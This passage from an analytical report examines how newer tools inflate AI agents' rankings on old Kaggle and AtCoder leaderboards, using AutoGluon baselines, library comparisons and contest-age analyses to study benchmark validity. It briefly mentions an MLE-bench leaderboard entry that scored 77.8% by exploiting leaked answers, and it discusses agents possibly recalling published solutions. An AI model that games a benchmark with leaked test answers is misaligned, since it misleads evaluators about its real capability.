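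Bönisch and Losaria also used a language model to list the technologies mentioned in 4,419 solution write-ups, mostly by top-ranking teams. The most common were LightGBM, data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones) and EfficientNet, a family of image networks that Google introduced only in 2019. They conclude that Kaggle's users adopt new tools quickly. If they are right, strong entrants in a 2021 contest probably had most of the useful tools of 2020, and an agent's advantage over them comes mainly from tools that appeared afterwards.

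The evidence is weaker for the rest of the field. Only some entrants publish notebooks or write-ups, and casual entrants may adopt tools more slowly. A write-up can also mention a method that failed. The mix of contests changes from year to year, so a rise in the use of language models may partly reflect Kaggle holding more contests about text. The notebook archive begins in 2015, so it can't show what entrants used in the Amazon contest.

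### Rules on outside models and data

Sometimes organizers forbade a tool that entrants already knew about. Kaggle's contest on detecting insincere questions on the website Quora opened in November 2018, shortly after Google published BERT. Quora banned outside data and supplied four sets of word vectors instead. Entrants also had to run their code on Kaggle's machines within a time limit. The final leaderboard therefore shows what people could do without BERT, even though some of them could have used it if the rules had allowed it.

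An agent that adapts a modern language model to that contest benefits both from newer technology and from breaking the original rules. To estimate the placement the agent would have earned at the time, an evaluator has to reapply the ban. Limiting the agent to models that existed by the contest's closing date isn't enough, because that would still allow BERT.

Many later Kaggle contests explicitly allowed freely available outside data and pretrained models. In these contests, the release date of a model or dataset is the more relevant limit. Requiring submissions to run offline on Kaggle's hardware also limited the size of the models entrants could use. A benchmark that checks only a file of predictions doesn't reproduce that limit.

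Imajuku and colleagues wrote rules specifically for agents working on AtCoder problems. An agent may use public libraries and search the web for general programming concepts. It may not open websites containing words such as "AtCoder" or the name of the problem, or reuse code that is recognizably another person's complete contest entry. It can use unlimited computing power while developing its program, but the program cannot exceed 512 KiB. That leaves almost no room for a pretrained network, so newer tools help an agent mainly through what it knows about algorithms.

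### Search techniques at AtCoder

Many entries in AtCoder Heuristic Contests rely on one of two general techniques. Simulated annealing starts with a complete solution and keeps making small random changes. In the food-delivery problem described earlier, a change might swap one order for another or reverse part of the route. The program keeps any change that shortens the route, and keeps a change that lengthens it by Δ with probability

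exp(−Δ / τ)

where τ is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At τ = 20, it accepts a change that adds 20 units of distance 37% of the time. At τ = 5, it accepts the same change only 2% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search escape from a route that no single small change can improve.

Beam search builds a solution step by step. At each step, the program extends its partial solutions in many ways, scores the results and keeps the best. If it holds 100 partial solutions and each has 50 possible next moves, it scores 5,000 and keeps 100. The method suits problems in which early decisions restrict later ones, such as a sequence of moves in a puzzle.

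Both techniques are decades older than the first Heuristic Contest, so entrants in March 2021 could have used either. People can still get better at applying them over time, including at representing a solution, choosing which changes to try and quickly calculating the effect of a change. Imajuku and colleagues stress that such details can dramatically affect the result, even when the overall approach is right.

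After a contest ends, AtCoder opens an official post-contest where entrants can keep submitting, and they often beat the best score from the contest itself. The best approach known today for a 2021 problem may therefore be better than anything on its leaderboard. AtCoder also publishes contestants' programs after a contest, so a researcher could search them to date the spread of a particular technique, though Imajuku and colleagues didn't do this.

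A contest organizer reviewed all 12 AI programs that reached an AHC performance of at least 2,000 in the main four-hour experiment and found none close enough to a human entry to suggest plagiarism. This makes it unlikely that the agents reproduced whole solutions, but they may still have used general techniques that people had refined since the contest.

Another of their experiments roughly indicates how much advice about technique helps an agent. On ten problems, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,167. When the researchers added prompts about improving simulated annealing, beam search and running speed, and let the agent refine each idea over three turns instead of one, the average rose to 1,264. It rose from 1,121 to 1,448 in short contests but fell from 1,213 to 1,079 in long ones. Because the experiment made two changes at once and used so few problems, it can't isolate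 the effect of the advice. The model had also presumably learned about simulated annealing and beam search in training, so a person meeting them for the first time might gain much more.

### AtCoder's judging environments

About half of ALE-Bench's 40 problems come from contests that ran on an older AtCoder system, labeled 2019, but agents use the 2023 system. The benchmark's copy of the older system supports C++17, and the newer one adds C++20 and C++23. Imajuku and colleagues had their agents write C++20 in the main experiments.

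Rerunning some old solutions on the newer system barely changed their scores or ranks. A simulated-annealing program typically keeps searching until its time is nearly up, so it automatically tries more changes on a faster processor. If the extra speed mattered much, the rerun solutions should have improved noticeably.

The rerun doesn't show what the original entrants would have written for the newer system, because an old program can't use a library or language feature that its author didn't have. Since the check covered only some solutions, it could also have missed problems where speed matters more than usual.

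## Automated software without an AI agent on old leaderboards

An agent's percentile on an old leaderboard reflects both the agent's own work and the tools it used. A tool-only baseline measures the tools' contribution alone. A researcher runs modern automated software on an old contest's data, submits its predictions unchanged, and looks up their rank. No person or language model works on the problem. If the software alone beats 90% of the field, an agent that beats 92% has added little.

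These baselines are the most direct evidence on tool gain, but measuring the gain requires comparing a baseline's percentile with that of a second run that differs only in using older software. Some of the experiments allow this comparison.

### What AutoGluon automates

AutoGluon is an open-source library from Amazon that predicts one column of a table from the others. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) write in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that a user needs three lines of code. The software detects which columns hold numbers, categories, dates or text, and converts each kind. It then trains a fixed list of models, including random forests, LightGBM, CatBoost and a neural network, with settings its developers chose in advance.

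Most of its advantage over rival programs comes from how it combines these models:

1. It splits the training rows into several parts and trains several copies of each model, leaving a different part out each time. Every row then has a prediction from a copy that never saw it.
2. It adds those predictions to the table as new columns and trains all the models again. This is stacking. If the neural network tends to be right where the tree models go wrong, a second-layer model can learn to rely on it there.
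3. It takes a weighted average of the second-layer models, with weights that work well on the left-out rows.

Much of this procedure came from contests, though none of it is specific to a single one. Erickson and colleagues write that experienced Kaggle users already knew many of these tricks. They cite the winning entry in Kaggle's 2015 Otto contest on classifying products as one example of multi-layer stacking. AutoGluon also got its best rank in that contest.

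### AutoGluon's placements in 2020

Erickson and colleagues ran AutoGluon on 11 Kaggle contests, with time limits of four and eight hours on a 96-core machine, and sent the predictions to Kaggle for scoring. The table gives the percentage of teams AutoGluon beat. The years are when the contests closed, except for Walmart and Allstate, where they are the years the paper lists.

| Contest | Year | 4 hours | 8 hours |
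|---|---|---|---|
| Otto products | 2015 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| BNP Paribas insurance claims | 2016 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Santander customer satisfaction | 2016 | 82.3 | 39.9 |
| Walmart shopping trips | 2016 | 38.4 | 39.3 |
| Allstate claim costs | 2017 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Mercedes-Benz manufacturing | 2017 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Porto Seguro car insurance | 2017 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Santander transaction values | 2018 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
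| Santander customer transactions | 2019 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| IEEE payment fraud | 2019 | 32.2 | 30.0 |
| House prices | still open | 79.1 | 78.4 |

After four hours, AutoGluon placed 42nd of 3,505 teams in the Otto contest and 39th of 2,920 in the BNP Paribas contest. With 24 hours, it rose to 23rd in Otto. The paper's abstract features the two four-hour results, but they are far from typical, since AutoGluon beat the median team in only four of the ten finished contests. The house-price rank means little because that contest has only a public leaderboard, which many entrants exploit.

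The paper's average of 70.4% for AutoGluon after four hours covers only the seven contests in which all six of the compared programs ran successfully. In the other four, AutoGluon beat between 32% and 42% of the field, and its average over all 11 was 58.7%. Doubling the time lowered that average to 55.0%, mostly because of the customer-satisfaction contest, where scores were extremely close. In later runs by Tschalzev and colleagues, an AUC of 0.8239 beat 47% of that field and 0.8277 beat 99%.

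Even 58.7% is probably too high for old contests in general. Erickson and colleagues picked four of the contests because Google's automated service had already done well in them. They also left out contests with time-dependent data and almost all contests that required joining several files, because current software handles both badly.

The experiment also tested an older program, Auto-WEKA, which dates from 2013 and was one of the first of this kind. On the same seven contests, it beat 20.6% of the field on average, 50 percentage points less than AutoGluon. The difference is a large improvement in automation, but it overstates the gain for a human entrant, since a competent one in 2015 had much better options than submitting Auto-WEKA's output.

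### Ten contests, one improvement at a time

Tschalzev and colleagues separated the software's contribution from the human one in their ten contests, which closed between 2013 and 2019. They first ran seven models with default settings and standard data preparation, then tried 20 settings for each model, and then 100. Next they added the columns from one published expert solution per contest, each of which had finished between 1st and 15th. Finally, they used the unlabeled test data to build columns in the contests where the experts had done so.

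The table shows the percentage of the field that the best of the seven models beat at each step. The last column shows AutoGluon's result with ten hours and no expert columns.

| Contest | Defaults | 20 settings | 100 settings | Expert columns | Test data | AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon access, 2013 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 99.1 | 61.8 |
| Otto, 2015 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 99.6 |
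| Homesite quotes, 2016 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 | not used | 99.3 |
| BNP Paribas, 2016 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.6 | not used | 99.2 |
| Santander satisfaction, 2016 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 92.0 |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2017 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | not used | 61.6 |
| Porto Seguro, 2017 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 56.2 |
| Santander values, 2018 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 99.3 | not used | 79.4 |
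| Santander transactions, 2019 | 43.1 | 50.1 | 51.8 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 49.8 |
| IEEE fraud, 2019 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 66.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 20.5 |

With 100 settings and no expert columns, the best model beat 85.5% of the field on average. This figure is somewhat generous because the best model was chosen after the leaderboard results were known. AutoGluon, which had no such advantage, averaged 71.9%. The researchers trained over 200,000 models, too many to repeat the runs, so small differences may be noise. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, AutoGluon's result in the satisfaction contest is 92.0% in one table and 79.2% in another.

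CatBoost reached the top ranks without expert columns in the Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Homesite contests, where the original entrants had needed a lot of manual work. AutoGluon also reached the top ranks without them in BNP Paribas, Homesite and Otto. Tschalzev and colleagues count six contests in which top performance still required human effort. They also tested neural networks developed after most of these contests. In nine of the ten contests, at least one of these networks outranked a simpler one representing what was possible earlier. The best single models in the Porto Seguro and 2019 Santander contests had been networks custom-built for the contest. Newer general-purpose networks reached the top ranks there too, but only with the experts' columns and the test data.

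In two contests, even the "standard" data preparation included a human discovery. For Mercedes-Benz, the researchers let the models use the row number as an input, because they couldn't reach the top ranks without it. In the 2018 Santander contest, entrants had found a leak that revealed the answers for some test rows. The researchers moved those rows into the training set, which grew from about 4,500 rows to about 12,300.

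These changes matter when comparing AutoGluon's results in the two studies, which share eight contests. AutoGluon's average on those eight rose from 57.1% in the four-hour runs of 2020 to 69.8% in the later runs. Without the two altered contests, it rose only from 66.5% to 69.6%, and the later runs also had more time. So there is little sign that four more years of development moved AutoGluon far up these leaderboards.

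### The same entry on different days of a contest

Kaggle publishes the history of its leaderboards, so Tschalzev and colleagues could also rank their entries against the field as it stood earlier in each contest. On the first day, the best single model without expert columns would have beaten at least 99% of the field in all ten contests. Against the final fields in the same analysis, it would have beaten 83.6% on average.

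The 2019 Santander transactions contest shows the decline most clearly. The same entry would have beaten 99.1% of the field after one day, 89.5% after a week, 68.1% after four weeks and 51.1% at the end. The available libraries can't have changed much in two months. People overtook the entry by working on the problem and reusing what others had shared, though the field also changed as new teams joined.

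An automated entry that would have led on the first day can therefore end up in the middle of the final field. The decline varied a lot between contests. In the Homesite contest, the best model still beat 99.2% of the final field. AutoGluon was never competitive in the fraud contest, where it beat 14.0% of the field at the start and 19.2% at the end.

### Newer libraries and published human solutions

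Comparing CatBoost with the older XGBoost comes closest to isolating a library's effect, because the data preparation and the number of settings tried are the same. Five of the ten contests closed before 2017, the year CatBoost was first released. For those five, the table shows the percentage of the field each library beat after trying 100 settings, without expert columns. The last column converts the difference to standard deviations, using the earlier bell-curve model.

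| Contest | XGBoost | CatBoost | Gain from CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon access, 2013 | 58.5 | 95.3 | 1.5 |
| Otto, 2015 | 88.7 | 84.5 | −0.2 |
| Homesite, 2016 | 91.1 | 99.1 | 1.0 |
| BNP Paribas, 2016 | 58.7 | 98.6 | 2.0 |
| Santander satisfaction, 2016 | 69.2 | 54.2 | −0.4 |

The average gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, but only Homesite's gain is close to that. The three contests with large gains all have categorical columns, which CatBoost converts automatically. CatBoost did slightly worse on the other two, which have no such columns. A correction for newer libraries should therefore depend on the kind of data as well as the year. The Amazon figure covers only part of the gain since 2013, because XGBoost didn't exist then either.

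Switching to CatBoost raised the AUC from 0.9678 to 0.9688 in the Homesite contest and from 0.8771 to 0.9086 in the Amazon contest.

CatBoost, the newer library, lost its advantage over XGBoost once the models had the experts' columns. Without those columns, XGBoost beat 68% of the field on average over the ten contests and CatBoost beat 79%. With them, XGBoost beat 90% and CatBoost 89%. From a regression on all their results, Tschalzev and colleagues estimate that expert columns add 20 percentile points, trying 100 settings adds 12.5, and using the test data adds 8.

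The largest gains came from single discoveries. In the 2019 Santander transactions contest, experts noticed that it mattered whether a value appeared only once in its column across the training and test rows combined. XGBoost with default settings beat 33.8% of the field without this information and 98.5% with it, and no newer library contributed to the improvement.

An agent may know such a discovery from solutions published after the contest. It then has an advantage over most of the original entrants, though not over the winners who made the discovery. That advantage is part of the tool gain, since a toolset includes published techniques, but a tool-only baseline doesn't include it. Subtracting AutoGluon's result from an agent's would therefore wrongly credit the agent with the winners' idea.

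The boundary between the two kinds of gain also moves, because software developers build successful techniques into new libraries. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) automated several steps that Kaggle experts used to do by hand, such as dividing one column by another or averaging the outcome for each combination of categories. Adding these steps to four models beat the best previous result on 24 of the 51 tabular datasets in TabArena. An agent using this software would do part of an expert's work without having to know the techniques.

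### Whether older contests give larger gains

Automated software ranked higher in the older contests. In the five that closed by 2016, the best single model beat an average of 95.4% of the field after 100 settings were tried, compared with 75.6% in the five later contests. AutoGluon's average fell from 90.4% to 53.5%.

Ten contests are very few for establishing a trend. The rank correlation between a contest's closing date and the percentile is −0.52 for the best single model and −0.76 for AutoGluon. With ten contests, only correlations beyond about ±0.65 are significant at the usual 5% level, so only AutoGluon's is. The 2020 results show a similar pattern but add little independent evidence, because eight of the contests appear in both sets.

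A falling percentile also doesn't show that the gain from newer tools is smaller in later contests, because the later fields may have been stronger or the later problems harder to automate. XGBoost is a useful comparison, since entrants already had it in every contest except Amazon's. Its average fell from 73.2% in the older group to 62.1% in the newer one, while CatBoost's fell from 86.3% to 71.0%. Most of the decline therefore appears even with a library that gave almost no advantage over the original entrants.

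CatBoost's lead over XGBoost was 13 points in the older group and 9 in the newer one. A larger lead in the older group was expected, but the whole lead in the newer group comes from the Mercedes-Benz contest. Ten contests are too few to show whether the gain from newer tools grows steadily with a contest's age. A convincing test would run the same old and new software on many more contests, with similar kinds of data in each period.

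Automated software ranked lower in an experiment on mostly recent contests. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared its own agent with H2O AutoML, another automated program, on 16 tabular Kaggle contests, 11 of them practice contests from 2021 to 2023. H2O beat 35.3% of the human entrants on average, and it beat the median entrant in only three contests. The agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, beat 51.4% on average. Entrants in those years could have run H2O themselves, so its modest rank is unsurprising. But H2O had only ten minutes to search for models, so the contests' dates can't explain the whole difference from AutoGluon's results.

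### Pretrained models for tables, images and text

In 2020, AutoGluon trained its models from scratch on each table. The best recent tools include networks pretrained on many other tables, and TabPFN is the best-known family. A user gives such a network the labeled and unlabeled rows together, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

*TabPFN-3* and its successors are strong. On TabArena, the default model in *TabPFN-3* (2026) had an Elo rating of 1638, about the same as AutoGluon 1.5's 1641 after four hours. It trained in about 5 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 347 seconds for AutoGluon. A few months later, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its strongest version beat two configurations of AutoGluon 1.6 in 79% and 82% of comparisons. In November 2026, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reported first place on eight benchmarks, although its lead over the best rival was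 within the margin of error on the six that use Elo.

These comparisons are all between programs, and none uses an old Kaggle leaderboard, so a 79% win rate over AutoGluon can't be converted into a share of humans beaten. Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025) used Kaggle leaderboards from 22 tabular contests in *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*. But they tested whether a language model could choose good settings for boosted trees and small neural networks, and didn't include a pretrained tabular model.

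A model like TabPFN-2.5, from 2025, would probably raise the baseline in some contests, but size limits would restrict its use in others. It handles up to 100,000 training rows and 2,000 columns. Five of the ten contests that Tschalzev and colleagues studied have more rows than that, and the 2018 Santander contest has 4,992 columns. The TabArena benchmark also leaves out data that changes over time, whereas adapting to such changes helped in several of the Kaggle contests.

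It is also unclear how much expert columns would still help the newest models. The automated steps in *TabPrep* improved TabPFN-2.5. However, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of two model families in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* and found that such steps mainly helped earlier versions and helped the strongest only negligibly. The two results are compatible if newer models have learned to find these patterns themselves. Even then, they might not find a pattern like the one in the 2019 Santander contest, whose discovery depended on examining the test rows.

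For images and text, the equivalent baseline would be a standard pretrained network, trained briefly on an old contest's data with default settings. The Kaggle baselines here don't include this test. AutoGluon also has tools for images and text, but Erickson and colleagues tested it only on tabular data. Jiang and colleagues ran their agent on 63 contests, including some with images, but reported H2O's results only for the 16 tabular ones. The gain from newer tools could well be larger for images and text, since pretrained networks replaced much of what entrants once had to build.

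## AI agents' results by contest year

If newer tools raise an agent's rank on old leaderboards, the agent should generally do better in old contests than in recent ones. Chan and colleagues plotted their 2024 agents' medal rate in each MLE-bench contest against the contest's end date. The agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but rarely in later ones. An advantage from newer tools would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks, and the researchers note that the later contests are often more challenging.

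### Low-complexity contests are older

Low-complexity contests make up 29% of the benchmark, but o1-preview won about 60% of its medals in them. The complexity labels reflect how long an engineer would need today, so a text contest that took people weeks in 2012 can count as low if a pretrained model can now do most of the task. The labels don't change the human ranking, though.

*MLE-Dojo* (2025), another benchmark built on Kaggle contests, scores agents from 0 to 1 based on their rank among the human entrants. In a 2012 contest on detecting insults in online comments, all the language models it tested averaged 0.995 together. The people they beat were competing six years before BERT was released. Labeling the contest "low" lets readers know that it is easy now, but doesn't show how those people would have done with a pretrained model.

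*ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei about an agent of that name, lists the years of 66 of the 75 contests. The median is 2018 for the low-complexity contests and 2021 for the rest. Adding Kaggle's closing dates for the other nine changes neither median. Of the 22 low-complexity contests, 14 closed by 2018, compared with 8 of the other 53. A comparison by complexity is therefore partly a comparison by age, and vice versa.

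### Medals in 2026

Agents have improved so much since 2024 that the original plot is now mainly of historical interest. The table gives medal rates for o1-preview, a system built at the Chinese company Baidu (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The FM Agent*), and ScienceFlow.

| Agent | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview, 2024 | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| FM Agent, 2025 | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
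| ScienceFlow, 2026 | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% | 70.2% |

The gap between agents' rates on low- and medium-complexity contests has almost closed. Progress on the low-complexity contests may have stalled. *ScienceFlow* lists five other results for 2026-era agents, and all five have the same 80.3% rate on those contests, while their rates on medium-complexity contests range from 57.9% to 64.0%.

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overall medal rate, apart from the 77.8% from the leaderboard entry that exploited leaked answers. Its agent won medals in 70.7% of the contests with 24 hours for each and 76.0% with 48 hours. It beat the median human in 84.0% with either time limit. These figures come from one attempt per contest, and the paper doesn't break them down by complexity.

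*ScienceFlow* also reports which contests its agent won a medal in at least once in three attempts. Among the 66 contests with a listed year, it did so in 44 of the 53 from 2021 or earlier and in 4 of the 13 from 2022 or later. The next table adds the nine contests without a listed year, using Kaggle's closing dates.

| Complexity | 2012–2018 | 2019–2021 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
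| Medium | 6 of 8 | 17 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| High | no contests | 6 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| All | 18 of 22 (82%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The agent still does worse in recent contests, but the decline doesn't seem to come from steadily improving tools. Its success rate is the same in the oldest contests as in those from 2019 to 2021, even though the oldest group has more low-complexity contests and its entrants had much weaker tools. The rate then halves within a few years. Most of that drop comes from high-complexity contests. In medium-complexity contests, one more medal in the latest period would have raised the rate to 78%, about the same as before.

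Newer tools could still give agents a large advantage in the oldest contests. Medal counts don't show how far above the medal threshold an entry finished, so an agent could narrowly win medals in 2020 contests and far outscore everyone in 2013 ones. Percentiles would show some of that difference, but these results don't include them.

### AtCoder performance by date

Imajuku and colleagues made a similar plot for ALE-Bench, showing each model's AHC performance by contest date, to check whether models had seen solutions in training. A model that relied on memorized solutions should do worse in contests held after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. No model's performance changed markedly at its cutoff.

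Newer techniques give a model released in 2025 a larger advantage over the entrants of 2021 than over those of 2023, so their effect should appear as a gradual decline in the model's performance across the whole plot. The researchers didn't estimate this slope, and a check for a sudden change at the cutoff can easily miss it.

Forty contests are also too few to detect a gradual decline. o4-mini-high averaged 1,520 and reached 2,000 in 15% of contests, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 450 points if its results are close to normally distributed. With 40 contests spread evenly over four years, its results would have to fall by about 120 points a year for the decline to be statistically significant. That is nearly 500 points over the whole period, almost twice the difference between o4-mini-high's average and the human average of 1,260.

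The mix of short and long contests could also create or hide a slope. o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 in short contests and 1,307 in long ones, so its results would appear to change over time if AtCoder held more of one kind in later years. A fair test would estimate the slope separately for each format, but each estimate would then use even fewer contests.

### Other explanations for a decline

Recent MLE-bench contests differ from old ones in several ways besides the tools their entrants had. Seven of the 17 contests from 2022 on are high-complexity, and most of them pose unusual problems, such as finding ink in scanned ancient scrolls or fractures in neck scans. These problems would probably be hard for an agent regardless of the contest's year.

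The complexity labels capture this difficulty only roughly, because they are based on the estimated time needed for a sensible solution, which may be far from a medal. The dog-breed contest is labeled low, but *ScienceFlow* reports an average error of 0.3525 there, lower than the median entry's 0.4721 but far above the bronze threshold of 0.0460. In a 2020 contest on how quickly mRNA vaccine molecules degrade, which is labeled high, the agent reached a medal-winning score after about four minutes on average.

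Medal rates also vary widely by type of task. In Chan and colleagues' breakdown, o1-preview won medals in 45.7% of attempts at converting one sequence into another and 42.9% of attempts at signal processing. It won none in object detection or in image segmentation, which means marking the exact outline of an object. If organizers have moved toward tasks like these last two, medal rates will be lower in newer contests even if newer tools have no effect.

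AI agents' scores can differ widely even between contests on closely related subjects. Two Kaggle contests about large language models closed in October 2023 and January 2024. The average score in *MLE-Dojo* was 0.135 on the earlier contest, which involved answering science questions, and 0.809 on the later one, which involved detecting AI-written text. *MLE-Dojo* cautions that differences in how it split the data may have affected these scores.

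Large datasets also make contests harder for agents, because an agent with 24 hours and one graphics processor can try fewer ideas on them. The 22 low-complexity contests take up only 158 GB of the benchmark's 3.3 TB. But older contests can have large datasets too. The two contests with the most training examples in Chan and colleagues' list are from 2013 (about 145 million) and 2018 (about 55 million), and ScienceFlow won no medal in either.

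People have had more time to publish solutions to older contests, and models may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They measured its familiarity with each contest by the probability its base model assigned to the words of the contest page and the five most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and the agent's score. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognize, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

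These tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o's medals came mainly from memorized solutions. They provide less evidence about newer agents, which use different models and may not need to remember anything. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, searches the web and academic literature for suitable methods before it starts. Learning published techniques is part of the gain from newer tools, but it would be a flaw in the benchmark if agents could score well by recalling test answers.

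### Separating the explanations with a regression

A regression could estimate how an agent's rank changes with a contest's age while holding the other differences constant. Percentile is a better outcome variable than medals, because a medal rate misses any progress in contests where agents win none. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, 9 of 17 contests produced no medals. *MLEvolve* (2026) uses an average percentile called "Beat Ratio", the average percentage of human competitors that an agent's submissions surpass.

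To put the percentiles on the score scale used earlier, the analyst runs Φ backwards on each one and fits

zᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁ ageᵢ + b₂ log(hoursᵢ) + b₃ log(sizeᵢ) + b₄ log(postsᵢ) + b₅ levelᵢ + typeᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the converted percentile of attempt j at contest i. The variables are:

- age is the number of years since the contest closed.
- hours is the time an engineer would have needed for a sensible solution with the tools of the contest's date.
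- size is the amount of training data.
- posts is the number of published solutions.
- level is the strength of the human competition.
- type is a separate adjustment for each kind of task.

The term uᵢ covers whatever else makes contest i easy or hard for the agent, and eᵢⱼ covers random differences between attempts. Invalid submissions have no meaningful score, so they need a separate analysis.

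To measure the level of competitors in each contest, an analyst could use a method from *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), which describes an agent called Agent K. The paper calculates Elo-style ratings for all Kaggle users and averages the ratings of those who won at least a bronze medal in each contest. It proposes this measure because contests vary widely in difficulty, and it lists Agent K's use of newer technology as a separate limitation.

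The coefficient b₁ is the average change in the agent's standing for each additional year of age. Without level in the regression, b₁ would combine the tool gain and the field gain. Including level removes the field gain only if ratings from different years are comparable. Including posts also removes any part of the tool gain that comes from published solutions.

The existing complexity labels would be a bad substitute for hours. New tools can turn a high-complexity contest into a low-complexity one, so controlling for today's label would remove some of the effect that b₁ should measure. To avoid this, raters would have to judge each contest's complexity as an engineer at the time would have.

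Even with ideal variables, 75 contests are too few for a precise answer. In Chan and colleagues' results, they fall into 19 task types, an average of four contests each. The contests' years have a standard deviation of about 2.75. If the agent's standing varies by one standard deviation between otherwise similar contests, and the other variables explain half of the variation in the contests' ages, the 95% confidence interval for b₁ is about ±0.12 standard deviations per year, or ±0.6 over five years. An error of that size would move a median entry to the 27th or 73rd percentile.

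The regression could therefore detect a very large gain from newer tools but not a moderate one. More attempts at the same contests would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between contests. Results from contests held after an agent was built can add evidence, because the agent and the human entrants can use tools from about the same period.

### How the choice of contests changes the headline

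In April 2024, Weco AI claimed that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors in Kaggle data science contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at that time beat the median score in only about 10% of MLE-bench contests. They concluded that the MLE-bench contests were harder.

One of these figures is the average share of people beaten, and the other is the share of contests in which the agent beat the median person. *AgentGA* reprints Jiang and colleagues' results for each of 16 tabular contests, which allows a comparison on the second measure. AIDE beat the median in 8 of the 16, so the gap is still very large, at 50% against about 10%.

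| Agent | Contests | Average share of field beaten | Contests above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 16 tabular | 51.4% | 50% |
| Best models of early 2024 | MLE-bench | not reported | about 10% |
| FM Agent, 2025 | MLE-bench | not reported | 51.6% |
| AgentGA, 2026 | 16 tabular | 71.1% | 75% |
| Pro² Agent, 2026 | MLE-bench | not reported | 84.0% |

Contest age can't explain AIDE's better result on the tabular set. Eleven of the set's 16 contests are practice contests from 2021 to 2023, so it is newer on the whole than MLE-bench. Tabular problems with clean data and a standard format probably suit an agent better than neck scans, and practice contests may attract less determined entrants.

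Li and colleagues report that FM Agent beat more than half of the human submissions in 51.56% of MLE-bench tasks. This figure doesn't show what share of humans the agent beat overall, since an agent could get the same result by barely beating the median in just over half the contests and finishing last in the others. Li and colleagues also suggest that FM Agent can "exceed the capabilities of the majority of human machine learning researchers" in some complex tasks. The leaderboards don't support this comparison, because they include casual entrants and, in many contests, people working with older tools.

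*AgentGA* reports its main result as "Exceeds % of Human", which is 100 × (1 − r/N) for an entry ranked r among N teams. Kaggle scored the final predictions as late submissions, so the agent's scores and the human scores come from the same test data. On the same 16 contests, AIDE with the same language model as AgentGA averaged 57.6%, and a recent version of AutoGluon, with no agent, averaged 57.9%. Both tools therefore beat more than half of the field on average, so AgentGA's own contribution is better judged by its lead of 13.2 points over AutoGluon (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 26.1 points).

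The individual results also don't fit a simple trend of better performance in older contests. AgentGA beat an average of 56.8% of the field in the five practice contests from 2021 and 2022, and 74.5% in the six from 2023. AutoGluon's average rose too, from 44.9% to 67.6%. Differences between the problems may explain much of the rise. In one 2021 contest, the test data came from a later period than the training data, but AgentGA chose its solutions by testing them on randomly selected training rows. Its internal score improved by 10% during the search, while its percentile on Kaggle fell from 31.5% to 26.0%.

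The choice of contests can change an agent's reported ranking even when its attempts are the same. Imajuku and colleagues calculated results for all 40 ALE-Bench problems and for a "lite" set of 10 that they chose as representative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average performance put it in the top 36.8% of AtCoder users on the full set but the top 54.1% on the lite set. o4-mini-high's rating fell further, from the top 11.8% to the top 48.2%, partly because AtCoder's formula gives lower ratings to entrants with fewer contests.

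## The same agents in past and current contests

Researchers can also enter the same agent in old contests and in recent or ongoing ones, where the human entrants have nearly the same tools as the agent. If the agent beats 80% of the field in contests from 2015 but only 40% in this year's, the age of the older contests may explain the difference.

We can use the earlier model to work out what such a drop would measure. In that model, a is the agent's standing among today's entrants if everyone had the old tools, t₁ is the agent's tool gain, t₂ is the tool gain of today's entrants, and g is the field gain.

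| Contest | Agent's score relative to that field's average |
|---|---|
| Old contest, original field | a + g + t₁ |
| Current contest, today's field | a + t₁ − t₂ |
| Drop from old to current | g + t₂ |

The agent uses today's tools in both the past and current contests, so its gain from newer tools cancels out. The drop in its standing between them therefore measures how much human competitors have improved, through skill or better tools, including any AI assistants they now use. This drop is the right correction for estimating the agent's rank among today's entrants. It doesn't show where the agent would have ranked with the tools available during the past contests, which depends on t₁.

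The calculation also assumes that the old and current contests are otherwise alike. In the comparisons so far, they differ a lot.

### Old contests with Kaggle's own test data

*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent of the same name and a benchmark called Kompete-bench. The paper reports two gaps between MLE-bench results and Kaggle results, only one of which involves newer contests.

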